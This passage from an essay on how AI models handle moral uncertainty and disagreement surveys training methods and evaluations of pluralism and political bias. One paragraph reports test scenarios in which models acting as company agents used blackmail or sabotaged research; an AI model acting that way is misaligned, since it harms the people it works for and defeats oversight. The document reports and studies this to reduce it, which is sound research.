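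Past behaviour is useful evidence, but the assistant can rely on it too much. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the 2026 edition that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The assistant can raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

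The user on the plane can't answer before midnight, so the assistant has to rely on some prediction. In some countries, though, a donor can pay money into a charitable account, get the tax relief immediately and choose the charity later. If the assistant has permission to use such an account, it can meet the deadline and leave the choice between animals and people to the user.

With higher stakes, there is a stronger case for looking for a compromise of this kind. Suppose an assistant runs an online forum overnight during a riot, and someone posts an angry message that could be a legitimate protest or a call to violence. The facts are as clear as they will get, but the forum's rules don't cover the case, and the moderators are asleep. The assistant can leave the post up, delete it, or hide it until morning. A view that puts free expression first and one that puts protection from harm first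 might score the options like this:

| Option | Free expression first | Protection first |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10 | 0 |
| Hide it until morning | 7 | 8 |
| Delete it | 0 | 10 |

If the assistant gives both views equal credence and measures their scores in equal units, hiding the post has an expected score of 7.5, compared with 5 for either alternative. As in the Jackson cases, the most sensible option is one that neither view ranks first. Committing to either view risks a result that the other considers the worst, and drawing lots always produces one of those results.

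People dispute how to compare the two columns, but this matters little here because hiding the post scores highest across a wide range of exchange rates. Suppose one unit on the second view is worth k units on the first. Leaving the post up then scores 10/2, hiding it scores (7 + 8k)/2, and deleting it scores 10k/2. Hiding scores highest whenever k is between 0.375 and 3.5, so people whose exchange rates differ by a factor of nine could still agree on what to do.

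It has much more force if the software can't hide posts. The assistant must then either leave the post up or delete it. With equal credences, it should delete the post if the exchange rate is above 1 and leave it up if the rate is below 1. My Favourite Option would avoid the comparison, but only by ignoring the stakes. The assistant can't act neutrally, so someone has to decide how much worse it is to leave up a call to violence than to silence a protest.

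The forum's owners are better placed than the assistant to choose the exchange rate. They can set it before the riot, publish it and hear complaints from users. If they don't, the assistant will still behave as though it had one, and that rate may come from nothing more relevant than how consistently its raters chose between pairs of answers.

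## Training a model toward a chosen way of handling disagreement

A developer who wants an assistant to commit to one view can use ordinary reinforcement learning. When the penalty weight β is small, this trains the model to give the answer raters favour almost every time, even if they favour it only slightly. The other behaviours take more work. For mixing, developers change the reward or the penalty so that several answers stay likely. For blending, they score each option by several moral theories and combine the scores. For reporting, they reward answers that cover many views, or train the model on a written account of how it should behave.

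### Matching the raters' preferences

The usual KL penalty ties a model to its starting point, so the starting model's leanings affect the result. Xiao and colleagues replace this penalty with a bonus for entropy. For a single prompt, their preference-matching method maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y).

At the best policy the slope, r(y) − ln π(y) − 1, is the same for every response, which gives

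π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), with the sum running over all responses y′.

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If 60% of raters prefer yes, the reward gap is ln 1.5 and the model answers yes 60% of the time, regardless of its starting point. Stopping ordinary training early would not achieve this, because the ordinary objective has a different optimum and stopping early only leaves the model partway to it.

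Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so a bonus for variety would reward a model for producing gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version that considers only responses resembling natural language. In their 2024 experiments, this version cut the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

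Neither model came close to a match. If a reward model scores two responses equally and the language model always gives the same one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Even the better model's divergence was about that large.

The formula also gives a share to each text, not to each view. If the model can phrase a yes in three ways and a no in only one, and every yes still scores ln 1.5 higher, it will answer yes 82% of the time.

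### Making good answers equally likely

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* keeps the penalty and changes the rewards. The method first separates good responses from the rest by their reward. It then picks a good response z that the starting model gives often, called the anchor, and sets the reward of every other good response y to

r(z) + β ln [π₀(z) / π₀(y)].

The rarer a response is in the starting model, the larger its bonus, which exactly cancels the disadvantage of being rare. Suppose the starting model answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10%, both answers count as good, and β is 0.1. If "no" is the anchor, the reward for "yes" is the anchor's reward plus a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, and the optimal policy gives each answer half the time.

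The paper tested this on language models and on a model that designs molecules. The outputs became more varied with no loss of quality, whether the penalty used forward or reverse KL.

For contested questions, equality may be the wrong aim. A view that 60% of raters prefer and a view that 40% prefer get the same probability if both are above the threshold, and the method does not raise the probability of a view just below it. Like preference matching, the method also assigns probability to texts rather than views. If a thousand good texts argue for legal euthanasia and ten argue against it, giving each text equal probability leaves the opposing view with about 1% of the total.

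Developers may want variety only on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with numbered roles, adding an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. Six roles answer each prompt, and each answer is rewarded for how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without a role number, the model gives a single standard answer.

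When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10 points. The added variety would suit brainstorming, but the method rewards any six answers that differ enough. On euthanasia, six different arguments for legalisation could therefore earn as much reward as a mixture of yes and no.

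### Setting the share of each view

Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each view should appear. For a contested prompt, the developer chooses a target q(v), the probability with which answers should express view v. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π₀) − λ D(p ‖ q),

where p(v) is the probability that the model's answer expresses v, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. (They write the two weights as 1/β and 1/η.)

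They prove that the new penalty changes only the frequencies of the views. If ordinary training would lead to the policy π* and express view v with probability p*(v), the new optimum for any response y that expresses v is

π*(y) × p(v) / p*(v).

The new objective multiplies the probabilities that ordinary training would give to all responses expressing the same view by the same factor. So if ordinary training would make a clear argument for euthanasia five times as likely as a rambling one, the new objective does too. The proof assumes that each response expresses one view and that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

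The frequencies themselves end up between the ordinary result and the target:

p(v) is proportional to p*(v)^(1−α) × q(v)^α, where α = λ / (λ + β).

Suppose raters prefer yes to no by 60 to 40, the model starts out evenly split, and the target is also 60% yes. The formula gives these probabilities of yes:

| Weight of the new penalty (λ) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | over 99.9% |
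| 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 68% | 69% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% |

With a large λ, the minority keeps nearly all of its share however small β becomes, but if λ is small, the reward gap can still reduce that share to about 1%. The theory guarantees only that a view with some weight in the target won't vanish just because β shrinks.

A developer could also use this objective to train reporting, by treating a balanced survey as its own category and giving it a target of, say, 90%.

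Estimating p for one prompt requires many sampled answers, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools answers across prompts. One language model identifies prompts that involve a chosen value, such as individualism versus collectivism. Another rates each answer on a scale from one side to the other, and training penalises the difference between the pooled ratings and the target. Dierking and colleagues think a pooled target is arguably more natural, because what matters in use is how often views appear across prompts.

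A model can meet a target pooled across many questions without varying its answer to any one of them. If the target is 60% individualist, the model could always take the individualist side on six questions in ten and always take the collectivist side on the other four. Someone who asked one of those questions repeatedly would get the same side every time, as with a model committed to one view.

Dierking and colleagues tested one Llama 3 model in two settings, and they call the evaluation preliminary. In each setting, they rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for a different value. The model came to favour the rewarded side, and its answers on the other value moved closer to the target. They did not test the harder case, in which the reward favours one side of the same value for which the developer wants a spread of answers. They also leave open whether the method preserves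 steerability.

### Learning the shares from surveys

A developer can train a model directly on the results of an opinion survey. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used log loss to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the share of respondents who chose each answer to multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys of Americans. On one question, 54% called education spending a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose one of two lower options.

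Jo measured the error by how much probability would have to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to make the model's distribution match the survey's. Training reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature cannot change how a model ranks the answers.

Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others. The gains were largest on related topics, such as trust in institutions after training on politics.

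The side effects were harder to predict. The survey-trained model did worse on a general knowledge test. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most common answers to a poll. That copy did better on the test, but it told jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories.

After the survey training, the model's written answers showed no discernible change, although the test prompts included the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo mentions this only briefly, but it may be the most important result for contested questions. The model had learned to spread its probability over the letters A to D, which is enough to simulate a poll but does not change what a user reads. The experiment used one very small model, so a larger one might apply more of what it learned to its written answers.

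### Blending theories in a learning agent

To train a model to find compromises, a developer needs to know how each view scores each option. For their trolley-problem agents, Ecoffet and Lehman estimate a separate value for every theory:

Qᵢ(s, a) = the expected total choiceworthiness, on theory i, of taking action a in state s and then continuing.

The estimate assumes that the combined agent makes all later decisions. If it assumed instead that theory i determined them, it would overrate actions that have good results only when later decisions follow that theory.

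Two voting methods have been tested for theories without a common scale. Variance voting rescales each theory's values to the same spread. Nash voting gives each theory an equal budget of votes for a whole episode, and a separate learning program for each theory can cast them for or against actions.

One of their problems has a natural compromise. If ten people are in the trolley's path, the scores are:

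| Action | Utilitarian theory | Rule-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Variance voting diverts the trolley when the credences are fairly even. If we rescale the scores within this one choice, diverting wins for any credence in utilitarianism between 23% and 88%. Nash voting usually misses such compromises, but it occasionally diverted the trolley when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without input identifying the opposing theory. Withholding that information made tactical voting harder.

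Nash voting also became more sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row. A program that uses its votes on a minor decision has fewer left for a major one, so it learns to save them. However, the programs often failed to settle on stable strategies. Variance voting was more reliable, except that it was sensitive to options nobody would choose.

The researchers supplied every score by hand. An assistant handling real requests would have to work out the scores from a description of the situation.

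### Scoring options with language models

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, with one copy for each theory. They divided each copy's scores by their standard deviation and added the results, giving each theory equal credence, which is a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The combined scores agreed with commonsense judgements of short cases 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models.

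This is weak evidence for MEC, because averaging several imperfect classifiers tends to cancel some of their errors whatever they measure. Also, the duty-based score is the model's probability that an action is permissible, which reflects how sure the model is, while MEC requires a measure of how much is at stake. The people who wrote the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described, but utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

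The test cases included no moral dilemmas, where a rule for moral uncertainty would matter most. Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged the system on 16 pairs of actions, and its ranking matched their moral judgements on 14. But all three thought it would not help an expert, and two thought it would not help anyone else either, because it gave no reasons. Giving no reasons is a serious fault in an adviser, but a less serious one in an agent that only has to choose between a few actions.

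### Adjusting credences to the situation

Szabo and Modgil propose changing the credence in a moral theory when that theory is hard to apply. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a duty-based theory. Each theory gets a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each action. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for saving the insulin because the robot's forecast is unreliable, while the duty-based theory gets 1.

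One rule multiplies each theory's credence by its reliability, giving 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 13% and 87%. A more cautious rule takes the smaller of the two, giving 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 20% and 80%. Both theories are fully reliable about saving the patient, so the credences there stay at 60% and 40%.

The adjustment doesn't change the choice in this example. Under utilitarianism, the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Under the duty-based theory, they score 0 and 3. Saving the patient wins by 1.2 to 0.2 under the cautious rule, and would have won by 1.2 to 0.6 with the original credences.

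Szabo and Modgil support the proposal with proofs rather than experiments. One proof shows that, with suitable reliability scores, either rule can turn any starting credences into any others, as long as none is zero. This should worry anyone who plans to use the proposal, because whoever sets the reliability scores can override the starting credences.

### Rewarding answers that cover many views

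In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for its coverage of views instead of giving it balanced surveys to imitate. They began with a public dataset of moral perspectives on everyday situations, which a language model had listed and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates, added perspectives where a situation had fewer than five, and trained a small model to measure how similar two perspectives are in meaning.

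The assistant learns to answer in two parts, a list of perspectives and a readable summary. The reward is

R = a × coverage + b × uniqueness + format,

where a and b are weights that the developer chooses. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match an item in the list. Each item can match only one reference, so a single vague sentence can't count for several. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed, and the format term adds up to 0.2 for following the layout. The assistant writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

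The researchers used another model to check the answers against the reference perspectives. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 16.6 before training, 27.2 when the prompt asked for many perspectives, and 46.7 after training without that request. The trained model also scored higher than an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters.

However, the reward doesn't penalise invented views. If an answer lists four of five reference perspectives, adding six distinct invented ones leaves its coverage at 0.8 and its uniqueness at 1, and gives it more chances to match the fifth. A penalty for unmatched items would fix this, but it would also penalise valid views missing from the reference list.

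Another weakness is that the coverage score comes from the list, while users are more likely to read the summary. The reward checks whether the summary reuses the perspectives' names, so a summary that names a view and dismisses it in half a sentence could still get the maximum score. Every reference perspective also counts equally, so the assistant has no incentive to show which views have wide support.

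### Teaching written norms

Coverage rewards require a list of views for every training prompt. Written norms, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, can apply to questions for which nobody has made such a list, if the model learns to act on them. But a model might learn to discuss ethics well and still behave badly when given a task.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. In the tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional company and can achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

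The researchers then tried ordinary chats in which the user, not the model, has the dilemma, and the model takes no actions. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful reply that follows the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misconduct to about 1% or less, the same reduction as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a separate, broader assessment.

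Training on advice about dilemmas carried over to conduct, but only when the advice was good. To produce the examples, Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats, though a model may memorise such a text without acting on it.

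These results suggest that a developer could teach reporting through a written norm and the reasons for it. But the tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, where the constitution's position is clear, so they don't show how a model would handle a question like euthanasia.

On such questions, we might not want the way a model gives advice to carry over to the way it acts. An assistant that explains both sides of a free speech dispute gives a student what they need. But if it runs a forum overnight and responds to an angry post by explaining both sides, it has in effect chosen to leave the post up. Since reasons made such a difference in these experiments, the training examples should probably explain why advising and acting call for different behaviour.

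### Who chooses the target

None of these methods determines what the model should aim for. Someone has to supply a set of shares, a list of views or a document:

| Method | What someone must supply | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | Raters' preferences | A reward model |
| Reward adjustment | A standard for good answers | The researchers |
| Stance-distribution matching | A share for each position | The researchers |
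| Survey training | A share for each answer | Pew's survey respondents |
| Combining theory models | A credence for each theory | Equal credences |
| Coverage rewards | A list of views | A language model, with human review |
| Written norms | A document | Anthropic |

A simulated opinion poll has a clear target, the population's actual opinion, and a better survey can correct a bad one. An assistant that gives advice has no such standard. Takeshita and colleagues justify their equal credences partly by a survey of philosophers, in which 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% duty-based ethics and 37% virtue ethics. A survey of the public might give quite different figures, and neither survey measures how likely a theory is to be true.

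Training a model to express each view equally often is not neutral, because the result depends on how the developer divides the views. If the positions on euthanasia are "legal" and "illegal", each gets half of the answers. If they are "legal for any competent adult", "legal only for the terminally ill" and "illegal", two-thirds of the answers will support some form of legal euthanasia. Philosophers have the same problem when they count moral theories, but a developer who splits a category can change the answers that millions of people receive.

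In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) leave the choice to the people who must approve a system before use, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects. These stakeholders select the moral theories and rank them, with ties allowed, so nobody has to give a numerical credence. A ranking is easier to agree on than a percentage, but it cannot show that one theory is only slightly more credible than another. Kolker and colleagues also exclude random choices, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Stakeholders who agree would reject random mixing between theories, whatever the target.

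Who should be asked depends on the task. A forum's owners can decide how much weight their own moderation assistant gives each view, but they have no special right to decide what a general assistant tells the public about euthanasia. An advantage of having the general assistant report the different views is that nobody has to set the probability that it answers yes, though somebody still has to decide which views to include.

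Any choice should also be open to revision. Fu and colleagues define the acceptable views as those that society accepts at a given time, so a list that is complete today will become outdated. Retraining a large model for every change would be expensive. Ecoffet and Lehman describe training their agents under many different credences, with the current credences as an input, so that designers can change the credences without retraining the agent.

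Developers could use the same methods to suppress a minority view as effectively as to protect one. They can set the target in stance-distribution matching to 95% as easily as to 60%, and a user who sees a single answer cannot tell which target produced it. If developers published their targets, outsiders could at least compare them with a large sample of the model's answers.

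## Testing which way a model handles disagreement

Suppose a tester asks an assistant a hundred times whether animal charities or health charities do more good, and gets a balanced comparison every time. The tester then gives it £500 to donate before midnight, repeats this a hundred times, and finds that it always donates to the same health charity. The assistant presents both sides when asked a question but commits to one when it has to act, so either test alone would give the wrong impression. Tests of what a model can argue and what it chooses can also give different results. Some of the models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it.

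| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one prompt | Whether the model mixes or gives a fixed answer | Several views inside the fixed answer |
| Reword the prompt | Whether the answer depends on the wording | Whether a stable answer is one-sided |
| Ask for a named view | Steerability | The default when nobody names a view |
| Count the views in one answer | Reporting | What the model does when it must choose |
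| Make the model act | Committing, blending or mixing in practice | The rule behind the choice |

A model can get a perfect result on one of these tests and still fail. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives option A half the time overall, which matches the population exactly but misrepresents both groups.

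### Repeating and rewording a dilemma

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 chose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was.

On 200 of the dilemmas, the researchers sampled 15 answers from each model and measured the entropy of the verdicts, scaled so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04, Claude 0.06, Qwen 0.09 and DeepSeek 0.16. One differing verdict in 15 would give 0.15, so GPT-4.1 and Claude hardly ever changed their answer. Part of this consistency comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.4, which turns a 60/40 split between two tokens into 73/27.

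Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%. A model can therefore look committed when a tester repeats one prompt but still give different verdicts to two people who describe the same problem differently.

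The format of the task mattered even more. Formats that required a verdict but placed the instructions or the explanation differently agreed only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers also gave the models the dilemma with no instructions, all three formats produced the same verdict in just 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement is probably measurement error, because another model had to translate the free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. Two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only 66% of them, though they agreed on 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator.

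When a model's verdicts shift with the wording, across many users they look like mixing. But the proportions depend on how people happen to tell their stories and how a developer happens to design the interface, not on how many people hold each view or how credible it is.

### Certain about each case, divided overall

A tester who can read a model's probabilities directly doesn't need to sample its answers. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, read them for 32 open models. Each model had to decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The test included 1,000 dilemmas for each of nine factors, such as the victims' ages or the number of lives at stake. The researchers began each reply with "Case" and recorded the model's probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token.

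The researchers measured confidence as the squared difference between a model's probabilities for the two choices, which is 0.04 for a 60/40 split and 0.64 for 90/10. Confidence varied more between models than between factors. In an earlier survey, people strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both. So a model's confidence on a moral question may reflect its training more than the difficulty of the question.

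The paper also separates two kinds of spread. Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average probabilities over all the dilemmas, and conditional entropy is the average of its entropies on each dilemma. If there are two dilemmas, a model that is split 50/50 on both has a total and a conditional entropy of 1 bit each. A model that is certain of "1" on one dilemma and "2" on the other also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but its conditional entropy is 0. Only the 50/50 model mixes, but a tester who pooled the answers could not tell the two models apart.

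For the paper's main result, Kwon and colleagues added noise by randomly switching off some of the models' attention weights while the models ran. At a rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people's average preferences. Total entropy rose while conditional entropy hardly changed, so the models' answers differed more from one dilemma to the next, but the models were about as certain of each answer as before. This complicates the paper's presentation of the result as a benefit of making models less confident.

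### Counting the views in one answer

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage by asking people whether an answer represented their own view. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, who each took three of 60 contested questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. An answer covers a view if the people who hold that view rate the answer at least 4 on average.

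On gun control, for example, there were six views. An answer that covered only the most common one, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view counts in proportion to its support, the same answer scores 0.66. Over all 60 questions the results were as follows:

| Answers | All views count equally | Views weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a single view (the largest, when weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
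| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Cover any view that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On a typical question, the models covered more than one view but missed most of the views people held. By the weighted measure, the average model scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have. DeepSeek V3 scored highest on both measures, but the ranking depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on 15 political questions and last, by the weighted measure, on 45 questions about values.

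An answer may score low even if it includes every view. A rating of 4 means the answer "mostly" represents the person's view, and someone who reads a fair survey of five positions may feel it represents theirs only in part. The model rankings were stable when the researchers tried other thresholds, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret. Each question had only about 60 participants, so the score for a view held by 5% of them depends on the ratings of about three people.

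The negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality (−0.41) comes from the same study, which compared seven models on 15 questions. A correlation of that size among seven models could easily arise by chance, but coverage and neutrality are different things whether or not they are correlated.

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each person would rate an answer, based on that person's written view and other ratings. The predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. Asking a model to find the views in a text without people's written views and ratings is riskier. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread sentences that concede a point to the other side. A model judge with these faults might give full credit to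 an answer that mentions an opposing view only to dismiss it.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views after the user revealed a belief. A coverage test should therefore include users who state their beliefs, since they may be the people who most need to hear the other views.

### Asking for one side and then the other

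Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model helps both political sides equally well. Each pair of requests covers the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as essays for and against a health policy. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies and passed a pair as even-handed if both replies were similarly deep, engaged and well supported.

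Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96% in a later round.

A model could score 100% on this test by writing a fierce one-sided essay for every user, as long as the essays for both sides were equally good. The test therefore measures whether a model is equally easy to steer in either direction. Anthropic scored the mention of opposing views separately, and the rates were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. Omitting opposing views isn't a failure if the user asked for a persuasive essay, but it means a model can be even-handed without mentioning them.

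Anthropic's own model was the grader, which is an obvious concern. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of sampled pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison between companies is also imperfect because the Claude models ran with their usual system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

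OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring defaults. It uses about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks each answer for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and unjustified refusals, then scores it from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The earlier models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, especially liberal ones.

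OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses.

### What 148,000 Swedish texts show

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, tested both defaults and requests on a larger scale. The researchers paired 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief. They worded each pair neutrally, in favour and against, and gave all the prompts to six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the 148,302 responses from wholly in favour to wholly against.

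With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true of Grok on only nine, and on 50 most of its texts gave only the case in favour. When the prompt asked for a side, all six models usually complied, 83–93% of the time for arguments in favour and 97–99% for arguments against. It took both kinds of prompt to show that GPT gives a balanced account by default but will argue either side on request.

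These rates are also relevant to *POW* (2025), which found that most models seemed unable to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. That study elicited political stances indirectly, and a model that seldom expresses a position on such tasks may still argue for it when a user asks directly. Testers should therefore try both indirect tasks and direct requests.

The Swedish "neutral" prompts are not entirely neutral. The paper's own example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. Excluding Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79). These proposals are politically opposed, so the prompts' wording probably influenced the texts more than any view the models hold.

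Average scores can also hide mixing. Grok wrote 12 texts in favour of a third legal gender, 25 balanced ones and 37 against, for an average of −0.46. A model that wrote 40 balanced texts and 34 mildly critical ones would have the same average. Grok's answer depended on the task, so someone who asked for a speech might have got the opposite position from someone who asked for a letter.

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Distance from a party's positions is also a poor guide to political lean. Party positions were coded as 1 or 2 points for or against each proposal, so a balanced model, scoring 0 on everything, would appear closest to the party with the mildest views, regardless of which side they favored.

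People have not yet finished checking the automatic labels. Each prompt was also a separate conversation, whereas ordinary users have longer ones. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says a next step is to include the user's history.

### A choice test at the quarry

Tests like these describe a model's behaviour but can't identify the rule that best explains it. To identify the rule, a tester needs a case where the rules lead to different choices, such as the flooding quarry. The tester would describe the shafts, give each option's score on Singer's and Kagan's views, state the rescuer's credence in Singer's view, and ask the model to act. The tester would then raise the credence from 0 to 1 in small steps and change nothing else.

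As the credence in Singer's view, p, rises, a model that maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC) switches from blocking Shaft A to blocking neither shaft at p = 1/4, then to blocking Shaft B at p = 3/7. A model that follows My Favourite Theory switches once, from Shaft A to Shaft B, at p = 1/2. A model that mixes in proportion to credence blocks Shaft B with probability p and Shaft A otherwise, so it has no switching point and always blocks one shaft.

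| Rule | p = 10% | p = 35% | p = 45% | p = 55% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | A | Neither | B | B | B |
| MEC with equal variance | A | A | Neither | Neither | B |
| My Favourite Theory | A | A | A | B | B |
| Bargaining, then the likeliest option | A | Neither | Neither | Neither | B |
| Mixing | B 10% of the time | B 35% | B 45% | B 55% | B 90% |

Each row is different, but no single column separates all the rules. At 35%, for instance, MEC and bargaining agree. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule give the same results here as My Favourite Theory, so telling the three apart would require a case with more than two theories.

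The tester should repeat each prompt many times, because even with 100 answers per step, an observed frequency near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A model that applies MEC imperfectly may also shift gradually from one option to another around a switching point, where the two score almost the same. Unlike a mixing model, it would still often choose neither between 25% and 43%.

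Changing the stakes gives a further check. If the scores for blocking neither shaft rise from 16 and 8 to 18 and 9, the MEC switching points move to 1/9 and 2/3, but the switching point for My Favourite Theory stays at 1/2.

#### If the prompt doesn't give the scores

In a more natural version, the prompt would describe the two theories in words and leave the model to judge how much is at stake on each. The model might then use a different exchange rate. If it multiplies Kagan's scores by k, it will switch when the odds of Singer's view, p/(1 − p), equal

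k/3 (from Shaft A to neither) and 3k/4 (from neither to Shaft B).

Equating the value of a human life on both views makes k = 1/2, with switches at 14% and 27%. Equating the value of a canary's life makes k = 4, with switches at 57% and 75%. So a model that first switches at 57% may be following MEC correctly, but with an unexpected exchange rate. Under MEC, the odds at the later switch are 9/4 times the odds at the earlier one, whatever k is. Under the bargaining rule, they are about ten times as high. The ratio of the odds is therefore better evidence of which rule the model follows than the positions of the switches.

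#### Has anyone run it?

No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. Ecoffet and Lehman examined how their trolley agents' choices changed with credence, but they had built the voting rules into the agents.

The closest design for language models uses values without numbers. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) pairs dilemmas in six languages with 9,260 descriptions of characters, whose values determine whether the right answer is yes, no or ambiguous. One dilemma asks whether it is acceptable to punish a fire chief who let his staff take wood from trees they had cut down and took some himself. The character paired with this dilemma values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes, so the right answer is ambiguous. A small Qwen model selected ten relevant considerations but discussed only two, both about upholding standards. It committed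 to yes by leaving out the character's concern for forgiveness.

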